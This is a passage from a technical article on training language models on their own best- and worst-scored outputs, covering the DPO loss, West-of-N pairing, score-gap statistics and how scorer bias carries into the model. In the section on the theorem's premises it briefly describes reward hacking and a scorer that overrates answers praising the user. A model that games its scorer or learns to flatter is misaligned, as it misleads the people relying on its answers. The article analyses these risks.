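# Training a language model on its own best and worst outputs: preference pairs, percentile filters and self-reinforcing bias

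## How a model's own outputs become preference pairs

Preference training adjusts a language model with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that should become more likely and one that should become less likely. Originally, people compared the answers. This is slow and expensive, so many developers now have the model write the answers and software rate them, then train the model on its own best and worst work. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts such a procedure as self-improvement if it runs without ongoing human annotation and each pass builds on the one before. Its definition allows outside components, such as a separate model that rates the answers.

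### The parts of the loop

The generator is the language model that writes the answers and then trains on them. (Reinforcement learning papers call it the policy.) It writes N different answers, called candidates, to each prompt by random sampling. A scorer gives each candidate a number. A preference pair consists of the prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reference model is a frozen language model, normally a copy of the generator from before training, against which the training procedure measures how far the generator has moved. One pass of sampling, scoring, pairing and training is a round.

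One kind of scorer is a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a rating. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) trained one on human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Another is a judging language model, an ordinary chat model with written instructions for grading. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge when building a family of Japanese language models. The generator can also grade its own candidates, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024).

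The fourth kind is a rule, which works where an answer is either right or wrong. In *Q-Reflector* (2026), for example, the model checks actions on a graphical interface from screenshots taken before and after. It writes five responses per input. Responses whose final verdict matches the correct label can be chosen, those with the opposite verdict can be rejected, and inputs without both kinds are dropped. The 880 inputs gave 559 pairs, so at least 321 inputs gave none. The rule checks only the verdict, so a response with the right verdict and a muddled explanation still counts as good.

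### One round, step by step

In this example, a model writes five candidate answers to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", and a scorer rates each one out of 10. The scores are invented.

1. The generator writes candidates A, B, C, D and E.
2. The scorer rates them 7, 5, 8, 2 and 6.
3. C has the highest score and becomes the chosen answer. D has the lowest and becomes the rejected one. This is the best-versus-worst rule. The score gap is 8 − 2 = 6, and A, B and E go unused.
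4. If all five candidates had scored 6, there would be no best and no worst, and the prompt would drop out.
5. After the same steps on some thousands of prompts, the generator trains on the resulting pairs. The updated generator writes the candidates for the next round.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) presents this loop as an algorithm with eight candidates per prompt. In this version, the generator changes each round while the scorer stays fixed, so the scorer has to rate text that looks less and less like its training data.

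### From a pair to a change in the model

Step 5 needs a loss, a number that training pushes down. The usual one comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and the method goes by the initials DPO. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between two hidden rewards:

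$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Before DPO, developers fitted a reward model to such comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train a generator to maximize average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It keeps the generator near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents the outputs from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

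This problem has an exact solution. The best generator multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned that solution around and wrote the reward in terms of the generator:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it sums over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt. It cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning. It is easiest to read with a shorthand, h(y), for the log-ratio of an answer, which measures how far the generator has moved on that answer:

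$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\, \log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen answer (w for "winning") and y_l is the rejected one (l for "losing"). π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the generator being trained assigns to the whole answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer. 𝒟 is the set of pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over that set.

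In the sky example, the generator and reference model are identical before training, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of C has risen by 2 and that of D has fallen by 5. With β = 0.1, the bracket contains 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7, σ(0.7) is 0.668, and the loss is 0.403. Each training step raises the probability of C and lowers that of D, with a strength set by the pair's weight. This weight shrinks as the two move apart, and has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.332 now. Pairs that the generator still has in the wrong order get the largest weight.

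β sets the price of leaving the reference model. To bring the loss down to the same 0.403, the two log-ratios must differ by 7 at β = 0.1, the value that Yuan and colleagues used. At the 0.03 of Lin and colleagues they must differ by about 23, and at the 0.001 of Wang and colleagues by 700. A small β thus permits a lot of movement. It doesn't say how much movement took place, because the learning rate and the number of steps also limit it, and the run with the smallest β of the three had a peak learning rate about a tenth of that of the run with the largest.

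This loss doesn't include the scorer's numbers, so it treats a pair scored 8 and 2 the same as a pair scored 6.1 and 6.0. The scores only determine which answers form a pair and which prompts are dropped, so the selection rule strongly influences what the generator learns. Some developers do include the scorer's confidence in the loss. The online DPO stage in *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) samples pairs of answers from the current generator, without selecting the best and worst, and weights both directions of the preference by a reward model's estimated probability that one answer beats the other. A pair with an estimated probability of 55% therefore has only a slight effect.

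### Where the rule came from

Machines that learn from their own labels are much older than language models. The usual citation is H. J. Scudder's 1965 analysis of pattern-recognition machines that adapt to their own decisions. Later researchers named the guessed labels pseudo-labels and the procedure self-training. Its weakness is that wrong guesses also become training examples.

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers, a reward model rates them, and the user gets the top one. The model's weights do not change. In *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged 43.0% on three sets of mathematics problems with one answer per problem and 55.2% with the best of 32. But the model then has to write 32 answers to every question. Training it on the selected answers is a way to get some of that gain into the weights.

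The basic DPO recipe of 2023 sampled two answers per prompt from the reference model and had a human pick the better one. Pairing the best answer with the worst becomes a real choice only with three or more answers, because someone must then decide what to do with the middle ones. Yuan and colleagues credit this pairing rule, and the repetition of DPO in rounds, to a 2023 paper by Jing Xu and colleagues on a different preference loss. That paper scored answers with a fixed outside reward model. In 2024, the West-of-N method applied the same pairing to training reward models.

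*HelpSteer2* includes both stages. Its dataset has two human-rated responses per prompt, and Wang and colleagues first labeled the more helpful response as chosen and the less helpful one as rejected, discarding ties. Ties are common on a coarse rating scale, and removing them left 7,221 of roughly 10,100 training prompts.

For the second stage they took 20,000 prompts and had the model write 10 responses to each. Their reward model rated these, and they reduced its ratings to one "goodness" score:

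$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

The goodness score used the weights that best separated chosen from rejected answers on a public test of reward models, with no weight on complexity or verbosity. For each prompt, the response with the highest goodness became the chosen one and the response with the lowest became the rejected one. The 200,000 responses therefore yielded at most 20,000 pairs, and at least four in five responses went unused.

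*HelpSteer2* illustrates the recipe clearly but is weak evidence that this extra stage improves the model. The score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose only from 41.8 to 42.5, with an uncertainty of more than 2 points either way. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model, the score fell from 30.7 to 29.2, a change about the size of the noise.

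### What developers do in 2026

The rule of pairing the highest-rated response with the lowest is still in use, now usually with filters. For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues take four responses per prompt, have gpt-oss-120b rate them, and pair the highest with the lowest. They keep the pair only if it meets a minimum score, a minimum score gap and a limit on the ratio of the two lengths. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) also pairs highest with lowest, and drops ties and any pair whose answers differ in length by more than 100 words. The length filters are presumably there because a generator can otherwise learn little from the pairs except to write longer answers.

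*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of Swiss open models, calls its version of the rule "MaxMin". The team's DPO stage raised the average on their development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. These gains are substantial, but they come from the whole stage (prompts, judge, loss and pair rule together), and the team monitored the same benchmarks while developing it.

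### Two neighbouring methods

A simpler approach trains only on the best candidates. In the sky example, the generator would learn to imitate C. D would be discarded with the rest, so training would not directly lower its probability. Liu and colleagues use this type of filter in the stage before DPO, keeping only responses that the judge scored 5 out of 5 on all five criteria. Those responses came from gpt-oss-120b itself, so at that stage the model learns from another model's best responses rather than its own.

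Reinforcement learning goes the other way and uses every candidate's score. In one set of experiments Xu and colleagues used GRPO, a common algorithm of this type, with eight answers per prompt. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other seven and pushes the answer up or down by the difference. Applied to the five invented scores, that comparison gives:

| Candidate | Score | Average of the other four | Push in reinforcement learning | Role in best-versus-worst DPO |
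|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5.25 | +1.75 | unused |
| B | 5 | 5.75 | −0.75 | unused |
| C | 8 | 5.00 | +3.00 | chosen |
| D | 2 | 6.50 | −4.50 | rejected |
| E | 6 | 5.50 | +0.50 | unused |

The middle candidates and the size of each score matter here. If D had scored 4 instead of 2, every push in the table would change, but the DPO pair would stay the same.

The choice of training method can matter even when the scorer stays the same. Wang and colleagues also used PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a model on the same goodness score. It scored higher than the DPO model on AlpacaEval 2.0 (33.2 against 29.2) but clearly lower on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions (0.563 against 0.633). The two runs used different prompts, and the DPO model had been through two stages of preference training, so these differences can't be attributed to the training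 method alone.

The best-versus-worst loop falls between these two methods. It uses both the top and the bottom of the ranking but discards the middle candidates and the sizes of the scores. It is unclear what a generator learns from a pair of extremes, since C and D may differ in length, tone and format as well as in quality, and the loss doesn't distinguish between those differences. It is also unclear what happens when the loop repeats and the generator trained on those pairs writes the candidates for the next ones.

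## Best against worst: score gaps and labelling errors

Scorers make most of their mistakes when two answers are close in quality. A ranking based on scores of 8 and 7 may well be wrong, but one based on 8 and 2 is probably right. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt gives the widest score gap available, and so the best chance that the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. This is the main argument for the best-versus-worst rule, which works well against random scoring errors but poorly against systematic ones.

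### How wide the gap gets

Suppose that the scores of all the answers a generator might give to one prompt follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected distance between the highest and lowest of N draws, measured in standard deviations, then depends only on N. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, computes it from an integral equivalent to

$$d_N = 2N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

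Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of draws that fall below x. The integral averages x over one candidate's possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the other N − 1 candidates all score lower. Multiplying by N, because any candidate can be the highest, gives the expected maximum. The expected minimum is the negative of this, so the expected gap is twice the expected maximum.

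The expected gap between the best and worst scores is 1.1 standard deviations for two candidates, 2.3 for five and 3.1 for ten. An approximation that Cook gives for large N puts it at 4.7 for 64 candidates and 5.5 for 200. Going from 64 to 200 therefore takes about three times as many samples but widens the gap by only 0.8 of a standard deviation.

Real scores are only roughly normal. Wan and colleagues plotted the scores that one reward model gave to many answers to the same question. The scores usually formed something close to a bell curve, but on some questions most answers scored high and a few scored very low. On those questions, the rejected answer is a clear failure and the chosen one is hardly better than average, so nearly all of the gap comes from the rejected answer's low score. Scores from a judge that grades in whole points from 1 to 5 are even further from normal. The gap can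 never exceed 4, and with 64 candidates several will usually tie for the top, so the choice among them is arbitrary.

### Random errors

Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus noise, and the two are independent with equal variance. Noise means error with no pattern across prompts. A reward model can give the same text the same wrong score every time, and that error is still noise if nothing about the text would predict it.

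With two candidates, the worse one gets the higher score 25% of the time. The score difference and the quality difference have a correlation of 1/√2, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, and two normal variables with that correlation have opposite signs in 45/180 of cases. More generally, if the chosen and rejected answers are d standard deviations apart in score, the probability that the label is wrong is

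$$P(\text{wrong label} \mid d) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

At the average gap for five candidates, 2.33, this gives an error rate of 5%. The true rate is higher because the gap varies from prompt to prompt, and narrow gaps add more errors than wide ones prevent. The statistics-software company Minitab lists the standard deviation of the gap for five candidates as 0.864. Averaged over all draws, about 8% of the pairs have the wrong label, compared with about 0.1% at 64 candidates.

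Noise still inflates the score gap. If quality and noise have equal variances, only half of the expected score gap is a gap in quality, whatever the number of candidates. The highest-scored answer is usually good, but its noise also tends to be positive. This exaggeration doesn't matter much for ordinary DPO, because the loss ignores the size of the gap, but it misleads anyone who filters pairs by score gap and treats a 4-point gap as 4 points of quality.

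### Systematic errors

A scorer is biased if it systematically rates answers with some attribute higher than their quality warrants. In this example, a bias towards long answers replaces the noise, so the score is quality plus 0.5 times length. Quality and length are independent, and each is measured in its own standard deviations.

The variance of the score is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is 1.118. An answer that scores one point above average is, on average, 0.4 standard deviations longer than average (the covariance of length and score, 0.5, divided by 1.25). The expected length difference between the chosen and the rejected answer is therefore

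$$0.4 \times 1.118 \times d_N = 0.447\, d_N$$

This comes to 1.0 standard deviation at N = 5 and 2.1 at N = 64. The table compares this scorer with the noisy one. All the table's figures assume normal distributions, and the averages over varying gaps are approximate.

| Candidates (N) | Expected score gap, in standard deviations | Noisy scorer: wrong labels | Length-biased scorer: length gap, in standard deviations | Length-biased scorer: pairs with the longer answer chosen |
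|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 25% | 0.5 | 65% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 8% | 1.0 | 78% |
| 64 | 4.7 | 0.1% | 2.1 | 95% |
| 200 | 5.5 | under 0.1% | 2.4 | 97% |

The quality gap grows too, and in this example it stays at twice the length gap for every N. Extra candidates therefore make the training signal more consistent without raising length's share of it. The shorter answer wins in about a third of pairs drawn from two candidates, which gives the generator many counterexamples to a preference for length. With 64 candidates, it wins in only one pair in twenty. Noise favours different kinds of answer on different prompts, so it mostly cancels over thousands of pairs, whereas the length bias favours longer answers nearly every time.

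Checking the labels would not reveal the length bias. At N = 5, the length-biased scorer ranks the worse answer higher in fewer than 2% of pairs, a lower error rate than the noisy scorer's. A careful human auditor would agree with almost every label and could still miss that the chosen answers are a standard deviation longer.

The weight of 0.5 is invented, and in practice length and quality are not independent, since a very short answer often leaves something out. A limit on the ratio of the two lengths, such as the one Liu and colleagues used for LLM-jp-4, reduces length bias fairly directly, but it does not address biases that nobody has thought to measure.

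### West-of-N

In *West-of-N* (a blend of "worst" and "best of N"), Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tested best-against-worst pairs on reward models. The pairs train a reward model to score outputs, and its scores later guide the training of a generator. The results are therefore evidence about the quality of the pairs, but only indirect evidence about what happens to a generator that learns from them.

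The method runs as follows.

1. Train a base preference model on existing preference pairs. It reads two answers side by side and estimates the probability that the first is better.
2. For each new prompt, sample N answers from the generator. Pace and colleagues mostly used N = 64.
3. Find the best and worst by tournament. Thirty-two random matches split the 64 answers into winners and losers. Winners then meet winners until one is left, and losers meet losers until one has lost every match. This takes 94 comparisons, against 2,016 for every possible pairing.
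4. Optionally, drop the less trustworthy pairs.
5. Train a new reward model on an equal mix of the original pairs and the new ones. The new model scores one answer at a time, because reinforcement learning needs a single number per answer.

The experiments used three datasets. Reddit TL;DR has 64,000 human-rated pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data has 170,000 human-rated pairs of chatbot answers, and UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers rated by GPT-4. The model was an 11-billion-parameter T5 for the first two datasets and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma for the third, both small and old by 2026 standards. On the human-rated datasets, the base model received half of the human labels and the synthetic pairs used the prompts from the other half, so the researchers could compare those pairs with the human labels they replaced.

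They evaluated each reward model in two ways. Accuracy is agreement with held-out human labels. For the best-of-N win rate, the reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a separate judge compared the pick with a single ordinary answer from the same generator. On TL;DR, the results were:

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy | Accuracy on high-confidence labels | Best-of-N win rate |
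|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus pairs from two samples each (naive self-training) | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best against a random other answer | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best against worst (West-of-N) | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

With 1,000 prompts, each win rate is uncertain by about one percentage point. The difference between 85.2 and 85.0 is smaller than this uncertainty, and the rise to 87.0 is borderline, but the rise to 90.4 is too large to be explained by noise. The judge was a small model trained on held-out human preferences, and it agreed with human labels on TL;DR only 71% of the time, so the win rates are more useful for comparing the rows than for measuring absolute quality.

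The order of the rows is consistent with random labelling errors. The base preference model agreed with held-out human labels 72.5% of the time, so naive self-training would have trained the new model on many wrong labels. In the noise example above, pairing the best of 64 answers with a random other answer gives roughly one wrong label in ten, while pairing it with the worst gives one in a thousand.

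Pace and colleagues also attribute the gain to the new pairs being made of the generator's own answers, which the reward model will later have to score, whereas the human-rated pairs consist largely of text the generator would rarely write. This probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell with the naive and best-against-random pairs, which also came from the generator.

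West-of-N improved the reward model on all three datasets, usually by at least as much as adding the other half of the human labels did. The gain was smaller where the base model was weaker, as on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the base model agreed with human labels only 66.9% of the time. When GPT-4 was used to check the labels, their accuracy rose with N and at large N exceeded that of high-confidence human pairs. This is good evidence that random error shrinks, but weaker evidence about bias, since GPT-4 may share some of the base model's preferences and neither accuracy nor win rate separates length from quality. The T5 and Gemma generators were also limited to 128 tokens (words or parts of words), so a preference for length could do little damage.

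### Filters and a repeated version

The optional step 4 filtered the pairs in one of two ways. One ranked them by the base model's confidence that the chosen answer was better and kept those above a cut-off. The other ranked them by the probability that the generator assigned to the two answers together and dropped the least likely. Both cut-offs were chosen using validation data. The confidence filter improved accuracy and the win rate. The likelihood filter improved accuracy less but made the reward model better at picking out the generator's best answers.

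The likelihood filter is needed because the best and worst answers become more unusual as the number of candidates, N, grows. Pace and colleagues found that the likelihood of the selected answers fell as N increased. Even at N = 64, though, those answers were orders of magnitude more likely under the generator than the text in the human-rated pairs.

The confidence filter's success was slightly surprising, because Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had found that filtering human labels by confidence made their summarization reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the difference. First, filtering shrinks the dataset, which hurts when every label costs money but matters less when a model can generate more pairs. Second, a person's judgment on a close call still carries information about what people want, whereas the base model's judgment mostly reflects its own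 error. The second explanation seems right, if incomplete, and it implies that the filter is most useful where the scorer is poor at close calls and well calibrated on easy ones.

In a repeated version, each round used the new reward model to improve the generator through reinforcement learning. The improved generator then wrote new candidates, and the latest reward model served as the base for the next one. Human pairs made up half of the training data in each round. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels fell, but the quality of its best-of-N picks rose. Pace and colleagues conclude that the model was specializing in the text it would have to judge. That is plausible, but growing bias would also reduce agreement with people. How a small preference compounds over rounds needs separate analysis.

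### The theorem and its premises

Pace and colleagues prove that, as N grows, a West-of-N pair has the correct label with probability at least 1 − 2ε, where ε bounds the base model's error. If that error never exceeds 0.05, at least 90% of the labels are correct in the limit.

The theorem rests on four premises, the last of which appears only in the proof:

1. For any two answers a and b to a prompt, there is a true probability P\*(a ≻ b) that a is the better one.
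2. The base model's estimate of this probability, P_θ(a ≻ b), is within ε of the truth for every prompt and every pair of answers.
3. With enough samples, the method finds a pair on which the base model is at least as confident as on any other pair.
4. For every prompt, some pair of answers exists in which one is better with certainty, or as close to certainty as one likes.

The proof takes three short steps. Let (b, w) be the selected best and worst, and (y, y′) any other pair. Then

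$$P^*(b \succ w) \;\ge\; P_\theta(b \succ w) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; P_\theta(y \succ y') - \varepsilon \;\ge\; P^*(y \succ y') - 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use premise 2, once for each pair, and the middle step uses premise 3. Under premise 4, the last probability can then go to 1.

Without premise 4, the guarantee is only the highest true probability available, minus 2ε. Near-certainty is realistic on a factual question, where some answers are plainly right and others plainly wrong. For a request such as "write a short poem about rain", a capable generator may produce no pair on which more than 80% of readers would agree. With ε = 0.05, the guarantee then drops from 90% to 70%. In the Bradley-Terry model, certainty would require an infinite difference in reward. The guarantee weakens further as a generator becomes more consistent, because its best and worst answers move closer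 together.

Premise 2 is more doubtful. It limits the worst error over all possible answers, whereas the 72.5% test accuracy is an average over ordinary ones. Selecting the highest-scoring answer favours those that the base model overrates by a wide margin. Suppose a scorer is accurate except on one answer in a thousand, such as one that praises the user, to which it gives an absurdly high score. Such an answer would appear, and be chosen, on 0.5% of prompts with five candidates, 6% with 64 and 18% with 200. The scorer's test accuracy would still look excellent. The ε in the theorem would have to cover the absurd answers as well, and once ε reaches 0.25 the theorem guarantees nothing better than chance.

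Pace and colleagues acknowledge that a large N could exploit the base model and reverse the gains. They cite earlier work on reward hacking, in which high scores come to reflect flaws in the scorer instead of quality. On TL;DR, however, they saw no such downturn up to N = 64. This is fair evidence for short summaries and that range of N, though GPT-4 did the checking. It doesn't necessarily apply to training a generator, where performance can decline at large N for reasons related to the rejected answer.

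Even when all four premises hold, the theorem covers only the accuracy of the labels. The length-biased scorer from the earlier example would produce nearly perfect labels at N = 64 and still pass that bias on to the model.

### Later work

These results date from 2024, and no one seems to have repeated them directly with current models. Parts of the method are still in use. *GRAM-R2* (2025) used three rounds of self-training on a reward model that writes out its reasoning. Each round started with 750,000 unlabeled examples and kept 500,000 after filtering for format and confidence, but the experiment did not compare best-against-worst pairs with other pairs.

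The closest later study is mainly theoretical. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, ask what a reward model learns from such pairs if the scorer never makes a mistake. They first solve a slightly simplified case in which the best and worst answers come from separate pools of N. With unlimited data, the learned reward of an answer is the logarithm of its probability of being the best of N divided by its probability of being the worst. When no single answer is common, this works out to

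$$r(u) = (N-1)\,\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \text{constant}$$

where u is the answer's rank, the share of the generator's answers to that prompt that are worse. The learned reward thus keeps the correct order, but it depends on rank alone and stretches with N. Take an answer at the 75th percentile and one at the median. After training on pairs from N = 2, the reward model gives the first a 75% chance of being better. At N = 5, it gives 98.8%, and at N = 64 virtual certainty, even if the two answers are almost equally good.

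In real best-versus-worst data, both answers come from the same pool, and no exact formula exists. With a perfect scorer, the better answer wins every comparison, so the loss keeps falling as the learned difference grows, and only the limits on the reward model stop that growth. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the reward model's outputs are bounded, the result approaches that of the simplified case very quickly as N increases.

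They also found that a large N causes a problem unrelated to scorer error. To rank the whole range of answers, a reward model needs comparisons between neighbouring levels of quality, such as top with upper middle and upper middle with middle. Pairing only the best and worst answers leaves these out. The best of five candidates comes from the top tenth of the generator's range on 41% of prompts. With 64 candidates, the figure is 99.9%, and middling answers almost never appear in a pair. A reward model trained only on such pairs would see few examples of a good answer next to a slightly better one, which is mostly what it has to distinguish once the generator is competent. The human pairs in the West-of-N mix presumably supplied some of the missing comparisons.

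Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when preference labels are scarce, since each label carries more information, and a small N when generating answers is the main constraint. They report that experiments on synthetic and real preference data support the predicted trade-off. Wan and colleagues provide limited related evidence from DPO. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for seven rounds on best-versus-worst pairs from mathematics problems, once with 16 candidates per prompt and once with a rule that stopped at between 3 and 16 candidates when further sampling seemed unlikely to help. Accuracy was comparable, and the rule needed progressively fewer candidates over the rounds. The second run also adjusted the scores according to whether the final answer was correct, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of N.

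## Why the lowest-scored candidate can be the wrong one to reject

More candidates make the labels more reliable, but they often don't produce a better generator, as Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. Under the best-versus-worst rule, going from 5 candidates per prompt to 200 brought no steady improvement and made one of their models clearly worse, and the rejected answer was the cause.

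### The Sweet Spot experiments

Xiao and colleagues used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which are small open models. They fine-tuned one version on chat data, and the model's developer had already trained the other to follow instructions. Each model answered each UltraFeedback prompt 5 to 200 times, and the reward model ArmoRM rated the answers. They then trained each model in a single DPO stage. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

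Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 23.8%. Training on best-versus-worst pairs raised it to 31.9% with two candidates, 45.2% with five and 46.9% with 20, but only to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The other three models' results fluctuated or eventually declined.

To find better pairs, Xiao and colleagues took 200 candidates for each prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their scores. They selected the highest- and lowest-scored answers, plus the answers closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven positions allow 21 pairings, and the researchers trained a model on each pairing from each of the four starting points, for a total of 84 models.

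In most cases, the best pairing was a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean score and a rejected answer two below. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best and worst of five candidates and 5 points higher than pairing the best and worst of 200. Pairs that were too close in score did much worse. The win rate was 34.63% when the chosen answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer was one above.

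A smaller set of runs with 400 candidates gave these length-controlled win rates for the same model:

| Position of the rejected answer | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: two standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| One below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
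| Two above | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues concluded from these results that the chosen answer should be the best of all N candidates and the rejected one should be the worst of five picked at random. With this rule, all four models improved as N rose from 5 to 200, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct slipped a little between 100 and 200. The gains also appeared with a second reward model, Skywork, before levelling off.

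### How much rests on two standard deviations

The worst of five answers isn't a close substitute for one that scores two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five averages about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean and falls below minus two on only 11% of prompts. Bringing that average down to minus two would take about 27 answers per prompt. Rejecting the worst of five probably works because the rejected answer's exact position matters little. When the highest-scored answer is the chosen one, rejecting an answer anywhere from the mean to minus two gives results within one point of each other. In the table's other column, however, minus two does better by 2 to 4 points.

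Xiao and colleagues also tried positions three and four standard deviations from the mean and found no real difference from the extremes. This adds little, because the selected answers were mostly the same. If the scores of 200 candidates are normally distributed, at least one falls more than three standard deviations below the mean on 24% of prompts and more than four below on 0.6%, so on most prompts the candidate nearest to either position is the lowest-scored one.

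The answer scoring closest to two standard deviations below the mean is only about the fifth-lowest of 200. Rejecting that answer instead of the lowest-scored one raised the win rate from 43.1% to 48.1%. Such a large gain from a small change in rank suggests that the lowest-scored answer is often defective in some unusual way, perhaps cut off or repetitive, though this is a guess. The evidence is stronger for avoiding the extreme low end than for choosing any particular position above it.

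The advantage over the published baseline is small. Meng and colleagues (2024), whose setup Xiao and colleagues followed, reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five candidates. The best result Xiao and colleagues compared with it was 49.1%, a gain of 0.9 points from 80 times as many candidates. That is 24 million answers instead of 300,000 for 60,000 prompts. The 49.1% matches the table's result for pairing the highest score with minus two, so it presumably doesn't come from the worst-of-five shortcut. The gain was larger on the uncorrected win rate (2.7 points) and on Arena Hard (2.1 points).

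Xiao and colleagues' own run with five candidates reached only 45.2%, so two attempts at roughly the same recipe differ by as much as the headline improvement. Sampling error on 805 questions is up to 1.8 points, and the tables have no error bars. The drop from 49% to 42% with 400 candidates is too big to dismiss on these grounds, but the smaller differences could be noise. Changing the loss may also matter more than changing the pairs. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, has a published score of 53.7% with five candidates.

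### Labels that never vary

Xiao and colleagues recorded the training loss for six of the pairings. Training on best-versus-worst pairs gave the lowest loss but not the best model, while the loss barely changed when the highest-scored response was paired with one two standard deviations above the mean. They conclude that very easy pairs lead to overfitting, arguing that the loss saturates as the score gap grows. But this argument inserts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which doesn't contain them. A better explanation is that the generator can distinguish a good answer from a broken one by some obvious feature, so it quickly lowers the loss on that pair and learns little about quality.

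The DPO loss also has an odd property when labels are certain. Take one pair of answers, and suppose that a share p of the labels favours the first. Let m be β times the difference between their log-ratios, the quantity inside the DPO loss. The expected loss and its slope are

$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = \sigma(m) - p$$

The loss is lowest where σ(m) = p, or m = log(p/(1 − p)). If 75% of the labels agree, the minimum is at m = 1.1, which at β = 0.1 means a difference of 11 between the log-ratios. At 95% agreement the difference is 29, and at 99.9% it is 69. At 100% there is no minimum, because increasing m always lowers the loss.

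β is supposed to keep the generator near the reference model. But Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that when labels are certain, the optimal generator never writes the losing answer, however large β is. Doubling β halves the difference needed for a given m, but if m is infinite, the difference is still infinite. In small simulations with three possible answers, DPO converged on the answer preferred in the dataset for every β tested. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show more generally that the best possible predictor has infinite log-odds wherever a preference is certain.

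Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, IPO, that gives the log-ratio difference a finite target. When two answers start out equally likely and the label always favours the first, DPO's optimum gives the first answer a probability of 100% whatever the penalty setting. IPO's optimum gives it 62% when the setting is 1 and 99.3% when it is 0.1.

This doesn't yet explain why more candidates should hurt. A self-generated pair normally appears in the data once, with one label, so the label is just as certain with two candidates as with 200. The difference lies in how consistently similar answers win or lose across the data. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if chosen and rejected answers come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the DPO optimum is

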